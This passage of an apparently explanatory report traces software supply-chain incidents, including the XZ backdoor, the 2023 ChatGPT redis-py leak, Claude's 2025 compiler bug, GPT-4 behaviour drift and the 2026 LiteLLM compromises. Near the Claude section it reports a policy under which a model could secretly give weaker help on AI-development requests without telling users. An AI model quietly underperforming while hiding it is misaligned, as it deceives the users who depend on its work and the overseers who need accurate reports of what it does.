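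These figures are good evidence against a SolarWinds-style attack on Debian's build servers, but weaker evidence against an attack like the one on XZ. This is because the service starts from Debian's copy of the source, which for XZ came from the altered release archive. Levsen also asks others to run rebuilding services so that users do not have to trust his.

Package registries are further from reproducible builds than Debian is. Debian compiles its packages centrally, while PyPI and npm accept finished files from maintainers and have no complete record of how those files were built. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) examines 34,005 packages from PyPI, npm and two other registries, using only information available to outsiders. Depending on the registry, between 53% and 87% of completed rebuilds matched the published package, ignoring harmless differences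 in details such as documentation. The share among all packages must be lower, because some rebuilds never finished and between 14.7% and 42.4% of packages had no valid link to a source repository. The main obstacle was finding out which version of the source the maintainer had used. A provenance attestation can supply that information, but only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages had one.

Container images are reproducible much less often. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (2026) found that only 2.7% of the image recipes it tested gave identical results without changes, and classified 78.7% as non-reproducible. *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* (2026) examined 18,904 past versions of Android apps. It found that the share of new apps that were reproducible had risen over the years, but that old versions became harder to rebuild as the build tools changed, so the best time to check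 a package is when it is released.

The shop's chatbot gets most of its libraries from registries and runs in a container image, so its developers can verify much less of it than a Debian user can. They cannot check the model's weights by retraining the model and comparing the results, because training does not produce exactly the same weights each time.

### Openness or luck?

In *Backdoor in XZ Utils That Almost Happened* (2024), the security expert Bruce Schneier writes that an engineer found the backdoor in time precisely because XZ is open source, and also that "We got extraordinarily lucky".

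Open source code did little to help Freund notice the XZ Utils backdoor, but it helped him much more once he started investigating. He could have timed slow logins in a closed program too, and FireEye found Orion's backdoor without the source code. But with XZ Utils, he could compare the release archive with the repository and see who had added the test files and when. Freund, who says he is not a security researcher, worked out most of the attack on his own. Debian also lets anyone run its unfinished versions, so he came across the altered library before most servers had it.

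Even without a lucky discovery, someone else might have found Jia Tan's backdoor, or it might have stopped working on newer systems. Red Hat's testers had seen memory errors in XZ by March 4, and Jia Tan gave a false explanation and rewrote the hidden files to make the errors stop. On March 5, systemd's developers accepted a change that would have removed the link between OpenSSH and XZ in later versions.

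But openness had also let a stranger take over much of the project, and no routine check exposed the backdoor in the five weeks before Freund reported it. If it had run half a second faster and caused no memory errors, he would have had no reason to investigate. Comparing a build from the release archive with one from the repository could still have revealed it.

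## The ChatGPT data leak of March 2023: a bug in a caching library

On Monday, March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users found the titles of other people's conversations in their chat history. The leak came from a bug in redis-py, a free Python library on ChatGPT's servers, and not from an attack. The bug became active after OpenAI changed those servers. Users noticed the leak first, according to Paganini (2023), in *OpenAI*. The company took ChatGPT offline and published a technical account that Friday.

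### One answer behind

A cache stores frequently needed data so that a program can read it faster than from its main database. ChatGPT's servers kept user information in a cache run by a program called Redis. The redis-py library carried the servers' requests to Redis and brought back the answers.

The redis-py library keeps a pool of open connections to Redis. A task on the server borrows a connection, sends a request, reads the answer and returns the connection to the pool. OpenAI describes each connection as two queues, one for requests and one for answers. The library matches answers to requests only by their order, so it gives the current task the next answer in the queue.

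This works as long as every task that sends a request also collects the answer. Suppose that Ana and Ben both open ChatGPT:

1. The server borrows a connection and requests Ana's chat titles from the cache.
2. Ana closes the page, and the server cancels her request before reading the answer.
3. redis-py returns the connection to the pool, with Ana's answer still on its way.
4. The server borrows the same connection to request Ben's chat titles.
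5. redis-py reads the first answer in the queue, which is Ana's, and Ben sees her titles.

The fault occurs only if the server cancels after step 1 but before reading the answer, a gap that often lasts only a few thousandths of a second. Before step 1, Redis has no request to answer, and once the server has read the answer, the queue is empty.

Ben's own answer is now waiting for whoever uses the connection next. A bug report to the library's maintainers, *Off by 1* (drago-balto, 2023), includes a short script that demonstrates this. The script stores the word "foo" under the name foo and "bar" under the name bar. It requests foo, cancels, and then sends three more requests over the same connection:

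| Request | Correct result | Result received |
|---|---|---|
| Value of bar | "bar" | "foo" |
| Ping (a check that Redis is running) | True | False |
| Value of foo | "foo" | "PONG" |

The ping failed because redis-py read "bar" where it expected "PONG", the standard reply to a ping. The last request then received "PONG". Each new request on the connection receives the reply meant for the previous one until something closes the connection.

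### Errors and leaks

Most of the mix-ups at OpenAI caused a visible error. A server that expected a list of chat titles could not continue if it received a number, so the user got an error message and had to try again. In a few cases the leftover data was of the type the server expected, and the server accepted it because checking the type cannot show which user a list belongs to.

Besides chat titles, the first message of a new conversation may have appeared in someone else's history. The bug may also have exposed payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time. A subscriber who opened the page for managing a subscription could have seen another subscriber's name, email address, payment address, and the type, expiration date and last four digits of a credit card. Some subscribers also received confirmation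 emails meant for others, which showed the card type and last four digits, but full card numbers were never visible.

The 1.2% figure includes everyone whose details may have been visible. OpenAI believed that extremely few of them had their details seen by someone else. It could not rule out a few cases before March 20, but had not confirmed any.

### What happened at 1 a.m.

The nine hours began when OpenAI made a server change that inadvertently caused a surge of canceled requests. The company did not say what the change was.

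A hypothetical example shows how such a change can turn a rare leak into a frequent one. Suppose a service sends 50,000 requests a second to its cache, cancels one in ten million during the dangerous gap, and accepts one in a hundred of the resulting wrong answers as valid. Counting only the first wrong answer on each connection, the service leaks data about once every 20,000 seconds, or less than twice in nine hours, which its engineers might never notice. If cancellations rise a hundredfold, the same code leaks data about 160 times in the same period.

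The ride-hailing company Lyft had encountered the fault at the low end of this range. In the redis-py discussion *BaseException at I/O corrupts Connection*, an engineer recalled that one server in Lyft's bike and scooter business took perhaps a day to develop a single bad connection. Colleagues often shut down the affected server and moved on. The engineer eventually traced the cause, pinned redis-py to an older version, and added a test to stop anyone from updating it by accident.

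OpenAI sent redis-py's maintainers a patch and tested its own repair. It searched its logs to check that messages were available only to the right users, improved its logging to detect a recurrence, and enlarged its Redis system to make connection errors less likely under heavy load. It also added a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. Such a check could store Ana's user number with her chat titles and compare it with the requester's. Ben would then get an error instead of Ana's titles, whatever had caused the mix-up.

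### An incomplete first fix

redis-py had once had a crude protection against this fault. If anything interrupted the reading of an answer, the library closed the connection, and the leftover answer disappeared with it. redis-py's *Connection task cancel doesn't clean up and hangs* (2022), a report from December of that year, traces the loss of this protection to a change in version 4.4.0. OSV, the vulnerability database, lists versions back to 4.2.0 as affected, so that change may not have been the only cause.

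The change was meant to help programs that keep a connection open to listen for messages and stop waiting after a set time. Closing the connection at every timeout could lose messages, and no request is awaiting an answer, so there may be no answers to mix up. The contributor who made the change argued that the code using a connection should control whether it closes, because that code can distinguish listening from requesting. Critics replied that only the connection itself has the information needed to detect a failure partway through an answer. The contributor accepted that the change had broken something and wrote that better tests would probably have caught it.

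Discussion of the bug began in December 2022. The *Off by 1* report followed on March 17, 2023, the Friday before the leak, and proposed closing the connection after a cancellation. By March 22, the maintainers were testing a different repair, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that a fix had been released.

The first fix, in version 4.5.3, protected only batches of commands that a program sends together. A canceled single command could still leave its answer behind, as redis-py's *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* showed with a better test. The original script needed a slow connection to Redis, because on a fast one the answer might arrive before the cancellation. The new script put a small program between redis-py and Redis that delayed all traffic by a tenth of a second, so the cancellation reliably came before the answer. Version 4.5.3 failed this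 test and 4.5.4 passed it.

The second fix was out by March 30, according to CVEfeed's *CVE-2023-28859* (2023). redis-py's *Releases* labels version 4.5.4 a security update and lists a change in 4.5.5 that made closing the connection optional. The library's change log describes this as reverting the earlier change and adding a new setting. Programs that listen for messages can therefore keep their connections open, and other programs regain the earlier protection.

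In its account, published between the two fixes, OpenAI said the bug affected only the part of redis-py that works with Redis Cluster, a setup that spreads a cache over several machines. But both test scripts used the ordinary client, so companies using redis-py without Redis Cluster also had reason to worry. ChatGPT was not necessarily still leaking, because OpenAI had tested its repair on its own system and its new ownership check did not depend on redis-py.

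### Who was responsible?

Altman first blamed "a bug in an open source library", which is a fair description of the defect. Developers use a library like redis-py to avoid managing connections themselves, and they can hardly be expected to test whether it returns the answer to someone else's request. The maintainers had also been getting public warnings for three months.

OpenAI was responsible for both the surge of cancellations and the missing check. The missing check seems to me the more important of the two, because canceling requests is normal and redis-py should have handled it.

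 redis-py has no concept of a user: Ana's chat titles are simply a value stored under a name. Only OpenAI's code could establish that the value was private and whose it was. A company cannot double-check everything its libraries return, but private data in a cache shared by millions of people is a narrow case in which one comparison prevents serious harm.

A vulnerability scanner would not have alerted OpenAI to the flaw. Debian's *CVE-2023-28858* notes that the first official record of the flaw was a response to the reports about ChatGPT. Updating would not have helped either, since no repaired version existed on March 20. OpenAI could have used Lyft's remedy of staying on an older version, but only if it had already diagnosed the fault or had read the library's bug reports closely.

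The compiler bug that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 raises the same question of how to divide responsibility between a component's makers and its users. Legal liability for components is a separate question, which the one case a regulator brought after the ChatGPT leak did not settle.

### The Italian case

Press reports of the leak led Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to open an investigation. On March 30, 2023, it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. Besides the leak, its concerns included the legal basis for training models on personal data, the information OpenAI gave the people whose data it used, false statements about people in ChatGPT's answers, and the lack of age checks. On April 11, the Garante agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, none of which concerned redis-py or the cache.

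In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. *OpenAI faces 15 million fine as the Italian Garante strikes again* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, breaks the fine down into €9 million for unlawful processing of personal data, €5.68 million for failing to comply with the measures imposed in 2023, and €320,000 for failing to report the leak to the Garante. About 2% of the fine therefore concerned the leak, and that part penalized the failure to report it rather than the bug itself.

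The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives a company 72 hours to report a breach of personal data to the competent authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The decision itself, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), records OpenAI's defense that it had emailed everyone who might be affected, including 440 people in Italy, and had notified the Irish authority on March 23, assuming that authority would pass the information on. The Garante objected that OpenAI had no establishment in the EU at the time of the leak, so no single national authority could act for the others. OpenAI did not set up its Irish subsidiary until March 24.

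OpenAI also told the Garante that the bug was previously unknown. That may have been true within OpenAI, but *Off by 1* had publicly described the bug three days before the leak.

On March 18, 2026, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision because the Garante no longer had the authority to make it. Under the GDPR, a company that operates across the EU deals mainly with the data protection authority of the country where it has its main establishment. The Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's subsidiary as the company's main establishment on February 15, 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that were complete by then. The court disagreed and held that the Garante should have transferred the entire case to Ireland.

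The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law, including whether it should have reported the leak to Italy. *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), by the law firm ADVANT Nctm, nevertheless considers the practical effect the same as if the Garante had lost on the merits. The fine and the information campaign are void. The Garante has removed the decision from its website and describes the removal as temporary.

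## Claude's degraded answers in 2025: a compiler bug

In August and early September 2025, the AI model Claude gave some users noticeably worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published by Claude's developer, Anthropic, traces the problem to three separate faults. Two were Anthropic's own mistakes, and the third was a bug in XLA:TPU, the compiler that translates model code into instructions for TPUs, Google's AI chips. Like the redis-py bug behind the ChatGPT leak, the compiler bug caused harm after a downstream company changed its own systems.

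### How the software picks a token

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token it knows, and the serving software picks one at random, favoring the likelier ones. Suppose that the online shop's chatbot runs on Claude and is about to greet a customer:

| First token | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Hi | 0.4005 | 0.4005 |
| Hello | 0.4000 | 0.8005 |
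| Thanks | 0.1500 | 0.9505 |
| Dear | 0.0450 | 0.9955 |
| All others together | 0.0045 | 1.0000 |

The last row covers many thousands of tokens, most of which would make no sense here. Their combined probability is only 0.45%, but if it stayed the same throughout a 300-token answer, the chance of picking at least one of them would be 1 − 0.9955^300 ≈ 0.74. To prevent this, top-p sampling goes down the list from the top until the running total reaches a threshold, typically 0.99 or 0.999 at Anthropic, and ignores everything below. With a threshold of 0.99, the chatbot chooses among the four greetings.

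To do this, the software needs the most likely tokens in order. Sorting all of them is slow, especially because Claude is too large for one chip and runs across tens of chips or more. A top-k operation is faster because it finds only the k most likely tokens, and Anthropic used an approximate version that was faster still. One way to approximate is to divide the tokens into groups, keep the most likely token in each group and rank only those. This can drop a token that shares a group with a more likely one, but it can never drop the most likely token overall. The errors should affect only unlikely tokens, where they hardly matter.

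### The missing top token

In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers discovered that their TPU software occasionally dropped the most likely token when the temperature was zero. Temperature controls how randomly the software chooses tokens, and at zero it should always choose the most likely one. The engineers added a workaround for this case but did not find the cause until August 2025.

The cause was rounding. Claude computes the probabilities in bf16, a 16-bit number format. Between 0.25 and 0.5, bf16 can represent only multiples of 1/512, which are about 0.002 apart. Both 0.4000 and 0.4005 round to 205/512, or about 0.4004, so "Hi" and "Hello" become equally likely. But the part of the TPU that does these calculations is built for 32-bit numbers, and the compiler converts some operations to 32 bits to make them faster. In 32 bits, 0.4005 is larger than 0.4000, so two parts of the same program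 can rank the two tokens differently.

As a result, the program can drop the most likely token. In a simplified example, one step calculates in 32 bits that "Hi" has the highest probability, 0.4005. The next step keeps only tokens with a probability of at least 0.4005, but it uses the bf16 numbers, in which "Hi" has 0.4004, so it drops "Hi".

The problem came from using extra precision in some steps and not in others. A compiler setting, on by default, allows the extra precision, which usually does no harm, so this was not a compiler bug.

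### The rewrite

In late August 2025 (the postmortem gives both August 25 and 26), Anthropic deployed a rewrite of its sampling code that fixed the mismatch. The engineers removed the December workaround because they believed they had dealt with the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug. On TPUs, the approximate top-k operation sometimes returned completely wrong results and could drop the most likely token. This happened only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests the chips process together).

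If a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes, the model might give "30" a probability of 0.97. When top-k mistakenly drops that token, the software picks from the tokens that share the remaining 3%, and the chatbot answers 14 or 60 days in a fluent sentence.

The bug was hard to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result depended on which operations ran before and after top-k, and even on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same code worked correctly on ordinary processors.

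Anthropic first saw the problem in Claude Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the rewrite for that model on September 4. Its public notice, *Model output quality* (2025), described the issue as resolved on September 9. Three days later, after noticing user reports consistent with the bug, the company added that Claude Opus 3 was also affected and rolled back the rewrite there. It could not reproduce the bug on Claude Sonnet 4 but reverted the change on that model as a precaution.

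While investigating, the engineers found that exact top-k was no longer prohibitively slow, so they switched to it and moved some other operations to 32-bit precision. They also worked with Google's compiler team on a fix. Anthropic warned that the switch might slightly change which tokens near the top-p threshold were included, and that a few customers might want to adjust their settings.

Google was responsible for the defect, and nobody could have found it by reading Anthropic's code. It is less clear whether Anthropic should have caught it in testing. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who observed that Anthropic's published test for the compiler bug prints its results without checking them. A test could automatically check that the first token from top-k is the one with the highest probability, as it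 always should be. But the bug depended so much on the surrounding operations that a separate test could have passed. The check would have had to run permanently in the live service, where it would either have caught the bug or kept it from appearing by changing the surrounding operations.

### Two mistakes by Anthropic

The other two faults were separate from the compiler bug. From August 5, Anthropic sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change in how the company distributed traffic raised the share to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so the fault affected a few users much more than average. On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured some TPU servers, which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious errors into code.

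### Why the evaluations missed it

Anthropic tests changes with benchmarks and spot checks, and releases them to a small group of users first. These steps did not reveal the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from a single bad token and can still answer a benchmark question correctly. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The three faults overlapped and caused different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to any one cause.

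The benchmarks were also too noisy. On a hypothetical benchmark of 500 questions, of which Claude normally gets 80% right, chance alone moves the score by about 1.8 percentage points between runs (the standard deviation, √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500)). If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, and Claude gets only 40% of those right, the average score falls by 0.32 points. Engineers would need about 62,500 questions for that drop to be twice the standard deviation. If 16% of requests go to the wrong servers, the score falls by 6.4 points, which 500 questions would be enough to detect, but only if the benchmark runs on the same servers as users' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run evaluations continuously on its live systems.

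Cesarano and Monperrus consider this a general difference between AI and ordinary software. A program with a mismatched library usually stops with an error message that shows where the problem is, whereas an AI system with a faulty component keeps running and returns plausible answers. In their example, a company re-indexes its documents, tightens a content filter and edits its instructions to the model within two weeks. The answers get worse, but response times and error rates stay normal, so the company may learn of the problem only from complaints. They want companies to record which version of each component produced each answer. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) says it takes between a day and several weeks to notice a provider's silent change, and recommends monitoring properties of the answers, such as their length.

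### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

Unlike Anthropic's engineers, customers who use a model through an API (a connection that lets their software send requests to the provider's) cannot inspect the serving software or reverse a change to it.

The best-known evidence that a model can change behind an API is *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), which compared OpenAI's March and June versions of GPT-4. One task was to say whether a number was prime, tested on 500 primes and 500 composite numbers. Accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, barely better than chance, because the June version called nearly every number composite. It also did not follow the instruction to think step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 improved on the same test, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

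Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test had measured a change in behavior, not a loss of ability. The study's first version had used only primes, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers without small factors, the March version called almost all of them prime. They concluded that both versions were guessing, with the March version favoring "prime" and the later one "composite". In one March answer, GPT-4 listed every divisor it had to try and then declared the number prime without doing the divisions.

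Chen and colleagues added composite numbers in their revision, which produced the 84.0% figure, and judged the March version's reasoning mostly sound in eight answers they inspected. The critics still seem to have the better argument. Chen and colleagues drew the composite numbers at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, and about two thirds of the composites in that range are even or end in 5. Someone who called those numbers composite and all others prime would also score about 84%. The result therefore does not show that GPT-4 could test for primes in March, or that it had lost the ability by June.

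The distinction may not matter much to a customer. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that software built on an API can break when the model's behavior changes, even if the model keeps its abilities. The June version of GPT-4 also tended to add text around the code it wrote, which is enough to stop a program that runs the code directly. A customer who monitored answer length would at least have noticed the change in the prime-number task immediately.

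### What customers can fix in place

The comparison was possible because OpenAI offered both 2023 versions at the same time for a while. Dated versions are still the main protection in 2026. The name gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07 refers to one version of a model, while gpt-5-mini is an alias whose target can change. In *Clarification needed*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a developer asks what the alias will point to once the dated version is gone, and whether it is safe to switch to the alias.

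Dated versions do not last. Providers announce retirements in advance, but the minimum notice in Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, *OpenAI models*, *OpenAI API Shutdown Dates 2026* and DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* varies a great deal:

| Provider and type of model | Minimum notice |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, generally available models | 6 months |
| OpenAI, specialized variants | 3 months |
| Anthropic, publicly released models | 60 days |
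| OpenAI, preview models | 2 weeks |
| DigitalOcean, which resells access to models | 14 days |

OpenAI may shorten these periods for safety or legal reasons. After the retirement date, requests fail with an error, which is inconvenient but impossible to overlook. Anthropic retired Sonnet 4 this way on June 15, 2026. Make, a company that automates office tasks, told its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* to choose another model before their automations stopped working.

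Providers also announce changes. For example, Anthropic warns in its release notes that Claude Fable 5.1 rejects two tool-call settings that other models accept.

None of these measures would have prevented the degraded answers in 2025, because a dated model name fixes only the weights, and all three faults were in the software and settings around them. A second supplier would have been more useful, because neither the compiler bug nor the misconfigured servers affected Claude on Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms, and the routing error was much rarer there.

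Customers can also test for silent changes. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method in which a customer requests a single token, records the probabilities the API reports, and looks for shifts over time. Hourly checks of 189 model services from ten providers over more than four months found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where customers might expect stability. When asked, the provider Nebius AI would not give details but said it makes changes regularly.

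Such a test would have had difficulty detecting the faults at Anthropic. With 0.8% of requests sent to the wrong servers, an hourly check would reach one of those servers about once every five days. The compiler bug affected the choice of token after the model had computed the probabilities, so the probabilities might have looked normal.

### Complaints about Claude in 2026

Users complained again in March 2026, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again found three causes, all in the products built around the model:

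- On March 4 the company reduced how long Claude thinks by default, because long waits made the program seem frozen. It reversed this on April 7.
- On March 26 it introduced a change meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, after an hour without activity. A bug deleted it again at every later turn, so Claude forgot why it was doing things. The repair came on April 10.
- On April 16 it told Claude to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. It withdrew the instruction four days later.

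Customers who used the API directly were unaffected. Evaluations had again failed to catch the problems, despite the improvements promised in 2025. The instruction to be brief passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of evaluations, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. Anthropic said that users' reports had made the repairs possible. Fortune (2026) reported that some of those users felt the company had dismissed their complaints for weeks.

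Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. But in June 2026 it released Claude Fable 5 with a safeguard under which the model could intentionally give less effective help with requests related to developing advanced AI models, without telling the user. Willison (2026) notes in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* that the policy was in the system card, the long technical document published with the model. A customer who had not read it could easily have mistaken the safeguard for a bug or a limit of the model's ability. After researchers protested, Anthropic apologized and kept the restriction but made it visible. According to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*, users would now get an alert when Claude refuses such a request or passes it to a weaker model.

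## LiteLLM, 2026: one AI gateway compromised twice

A company that wants a second AI model provider often uses an AI gateway, a program that passes requests from the company's applications to whichever provider is available. LiteLLM is a free, open-source gateway and one of the most popular, with 97 million downloads a month according to ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*. In March 2026, and again in October, attackers published versions of LiteLLM that stole credentials.

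Every provider has its own request format. If the online shop's chatbot uses LiteLLM, the developers write all requests in one format. The gateway translates them for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, and translates the answers back. When one provider fails, the gateway can send the same request to another. It also tracks what each team in the company spends on models.

LiteLLM needs an API key for every provider, because providers bill the owner of the key. The shop stores these keys in the gateway and gives its developers virtual keys, which work only there and which the shop can cancel one at a time. This is safer than copying the real keys into dozens of applications, but an intruder who gets into the gateway may get all the real keys. Microsoft (2026) investigated break-ins at several kinds of AI infrastructure and found that the intruders could reach provider keys, virtual keys and database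 logins.

Many developers use LiteLLM only as a library inside their own programs. Their copies run on laptops and build servers, which often hold passwords and cloud keys unrelated to AI.

### March: from a security scanner to PyPI

The March attack began with Trivy, a free vulnerability scanner from Aqua Security. Aqua disclosed a break-in on March 1 and started replacing its credentials. The security company Trend Micro quotes Aqua's later admission that it did not replace them all at once, so the intruders may have seen some of the new ones. On March 19 a criminal group called TeamPCP used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

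The group also altered an add-on that runs Trivy in build pipelines on GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their source code. Pipelines usually select a version of an add-on by its tag, a label that the add-on's owner can move to different code. Datadog Security Labs reports that the attackers moved 76 of the 77 tags to malicious code. Even teams that had deliberately stayed on an old version therefore received the malware.

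LiteLLM's developers used Trivy to check their own software. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), who run the company behind LiteLLM, also called LiteLLM, name three weaknesses that let attackers in through the scanner. The build pipeline did not pin Trivy to a fixed version, so it automatically installed the malicious one. All steps of the pipeline shared one environment, and that environment permanently contained the credentials for publishing LiteLLM. Trivy only had to read code and report on it, but this setup also let it read the token for uploading packages to PyPI.

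On March 24, at 10:39 UTC, the attackers used this token to upload LiteLLM 1.82.7 directly to PyPI, bypassing LiteLLM's pipeline. They uploaded 1.82.8 the same way soon afterwards. The source repository remained free of malicious code, and The Decoder's *Popular AI proxy LiteLLM got hacked with malware* (2026) notes that it contained no release matching either version.

### A file that runs whenever Python starts

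Both versions contained the same malware. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) explains that in 1.82.7 the malware ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's gateway module. Version 1.82.8 also included a Python startup file that ran the malware every time Python started in the affected environment.

Packages can legitimately use startup files, whose names end in .pth, to point Python to other folders that contain code. These files sit in the folder where Python keeps installed packages. Python reads all of them whenever it starts and can also execute code in them, which some developer tools rely on. This happens before Python runs the user's own program, so the code runs even if that program never uses the package.

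Suppose a developer at the shop tries a tool for building AI agents, which installs LiteLLM as a transitive dependency, and then forgets about the tool. The next morning she runs a ten-line script that converts a spreadsheet. When Python starts, it reads the startup file and runs the malware, which copies her passwords and cloud keys while the script converts the spreadsheet normally.

Checking for the malware with pip could set it off, because pip is a Python program. In March, LiteLLM told users to run a pip command to check which version they had installed. In October, it warned them to delete the malicious files before running pip, as IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports.

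The startup file also exposed the March attack. The malware launched a second copy of Python to do its work. That copy read the startup file too and launched a third, and so on until the computer ran out of memory. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* describes how this froze the computer of Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, who traced the problem to the file and published his findings.

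### How long, and how many?

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says that the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, and many later reports repeat this. PyPI, which runs the registry and is better placed to know, gives 2 hours and 32 minutes in its *Incident Report*. The first user report arrived after 1 hour and 19 minutes, and PyPI quarantined the package 1 hour and 12 minutes later, which blocked further downloads.

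The download figures support PyPI as well. It counted more than 119,000 downloads of the two bad versions. LiteLLM normally gets 15 to 20 million installs a week, or about 1,700 a minute, which would be only 68,000 in 40 minutes for all versions together. Over 152 minutes the figures fit:

1,700 × 152 ≈ 258,000 installs

119,000 / 258,000 ≈ 0.46

PyPI estimates that 40 to 50% of all installs therefore took the newest release, whatever it contained. The share may have been somewhat lower, because the 1,700 figure is an average that includes nights and weekends, and March 24 was a Tuesday.

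TechRadar's *Top LLM PyPl package compromised to steal user details* repeated an early claim of up to 500,000 downloads, almost twice the expected number of installs for all versions in that time. Even the 119,000 figure doesn't measure the number of victims, because many build pipelines reinstall every package on each run, so one company may account for hundreds of downloads. Version 1.82.7 also did nothing until a program loaded the gateway module. On the other hand, a quarantine does not remove copies already installed.

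### What the attackers took

In August, Hudson Rock's *Largest AI Supply Chain Breach of 2026* (2026) described an archive of the stolen data containing 433,909 files, or 153 gigabytes. Hudson Rock, which sells intelligence about such thefts, would not say how it had obtained the archive. It matched 118,829 of the files to 2,488 corporate domains, including those of Amazon Web Services, Samsung, Cisco and Siemens. Each of these files was a dump of the settings and credentials on a build machine. Another security company, CloudSEK, independently counted nearly 2,500 organizations but stressed that its figures showed exposure, not confirmed break-ins, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026).

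Most of the archive probably came from the earlier attack on Trivy, although both reports' headlines attribute it to LiteLLM. According to CPO Magazine, a third security company, SOCRadar, found from the timestamps that the records begin at 18:05 on March 19. That is 22 minutes after the attackers moved the tags of Trivy's add-on and almost five days before the first bad version of LiteLLM. The Trivy attack had already exposed 95% of the organizations. About 125 appear in the archive only because of LiteLLM, though some of the others may have lost more credentials through LiteLLM.

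Many victims will never learn that their credentials were stolen, because nobody can tell whom to warn when a dump contains database passwords and cloud keys but no company name, email address or server name. Even when a dump does contain a name, the name can point to the wrong company. One dump contained an email address at the broadcaster SiriusXM, but the server names showed that the machine belonged to its subsidiary AdsWizz.

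Some of those who did hear reacted slowly. A large American technology company told the security researcher Kevin Beaumont that it had replaced all its stolen credentials. He tested the stolen credentials about five months after the theft, as the company's rules for outside researchers allowed, and almost all of them still worked.

The clearest case of damage through LiteLLM is Mercor, a startup that supplies AI training data and has publicly confirmed the connection. Hudson Rock's *From CI Pipeline to Ransomware & Breaches* cites reports that intruders took about four terabytes from Mercor, including source code and the Social Security numbers and biometric data of more than 40,000 contractors. Meta paused a large contract with the company. Hudson Rock links the theft of Cisco's source code and a break-in at the European Commission's cloud account to Trivy rather than LiteLLM. An extortion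 group claims to have 250 gigabytes from the financial company S&P Global and 700 from Guesty, which makes software for managing rental properties. For these two companies, Hudson Rock inferred the likely route from the credentials in the archive.

On March 27, the attackers also used stolen publishing tokens to publish two malicious versions of a package from the telephone company Telnyx.

### October: the project's own pipeline

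LiteLLM's developers rebuilt their release process after March. They planned separate environments for tests, security scans and publishing, so that a scanner could no longer read publishing credentials. They replaced the permanent PyPI token with PyPI's Trusted Publishers system, which gives a specific build pipeline a short-lived token. They signed their container images and moved releases to a private repository. Only one account, tied to a particular laptop in the office, could publish.

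In the week of October 21 they relaxed this last rule so that any engineer could start a release if another approved it. LiteLLM's analysis, quoted in TechTrenches' *Your LLM Fallback Covers One Failure in Three*, attributes the change to a "temporary push for more frequent releases".

On October 21, in LiteLLM's words, "our own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. It was on PyPI from 11:39 until about 13:20, and the container images stayed available until 14:20.

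LiteLLM's first explanation was wrong in important respects. That day its staff had found an unfamiliar user account on an internal copy of the gateway that was open to the internet. They suspected that the attacker had got in through a recently patched vulnerability and had found GitHub tokens in the logs. According to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, tokens might have got there because Claude Code sometimes includes a user's GitHub token in a response, which the gateway may then log.

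LiteLLM's root-cause analysis, published on October 23, starts with May 27, when someone on the team accidentally put a configuration file in a public repository. The file contained the master key to the company's experimental Agent Platform, a service whose AI agents could propose changes to code. The team deleted the file about three hours later, as GitGuardian's *Inside the LiteLLM hack* (2026) recounts, and marked the exposed keys for revocation. But nobody revoked the master key, so anyone who had copied it could still use it.

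The attacker did so 136 days later. From then on, each credential led to the next:

| Credential | How the attacker got it | What the attacker did with it |
|---|---|---|
| Master key to the Agent Platform | From the public repository | Entered the platform on October 10 |
| GitHub token of an organization owner | From the platform | Stole two more tokens, then overrode the protection of the release code |
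| GitHub token of a second engineer | Through a build pipeline on GitHub | Approved the malicious release |
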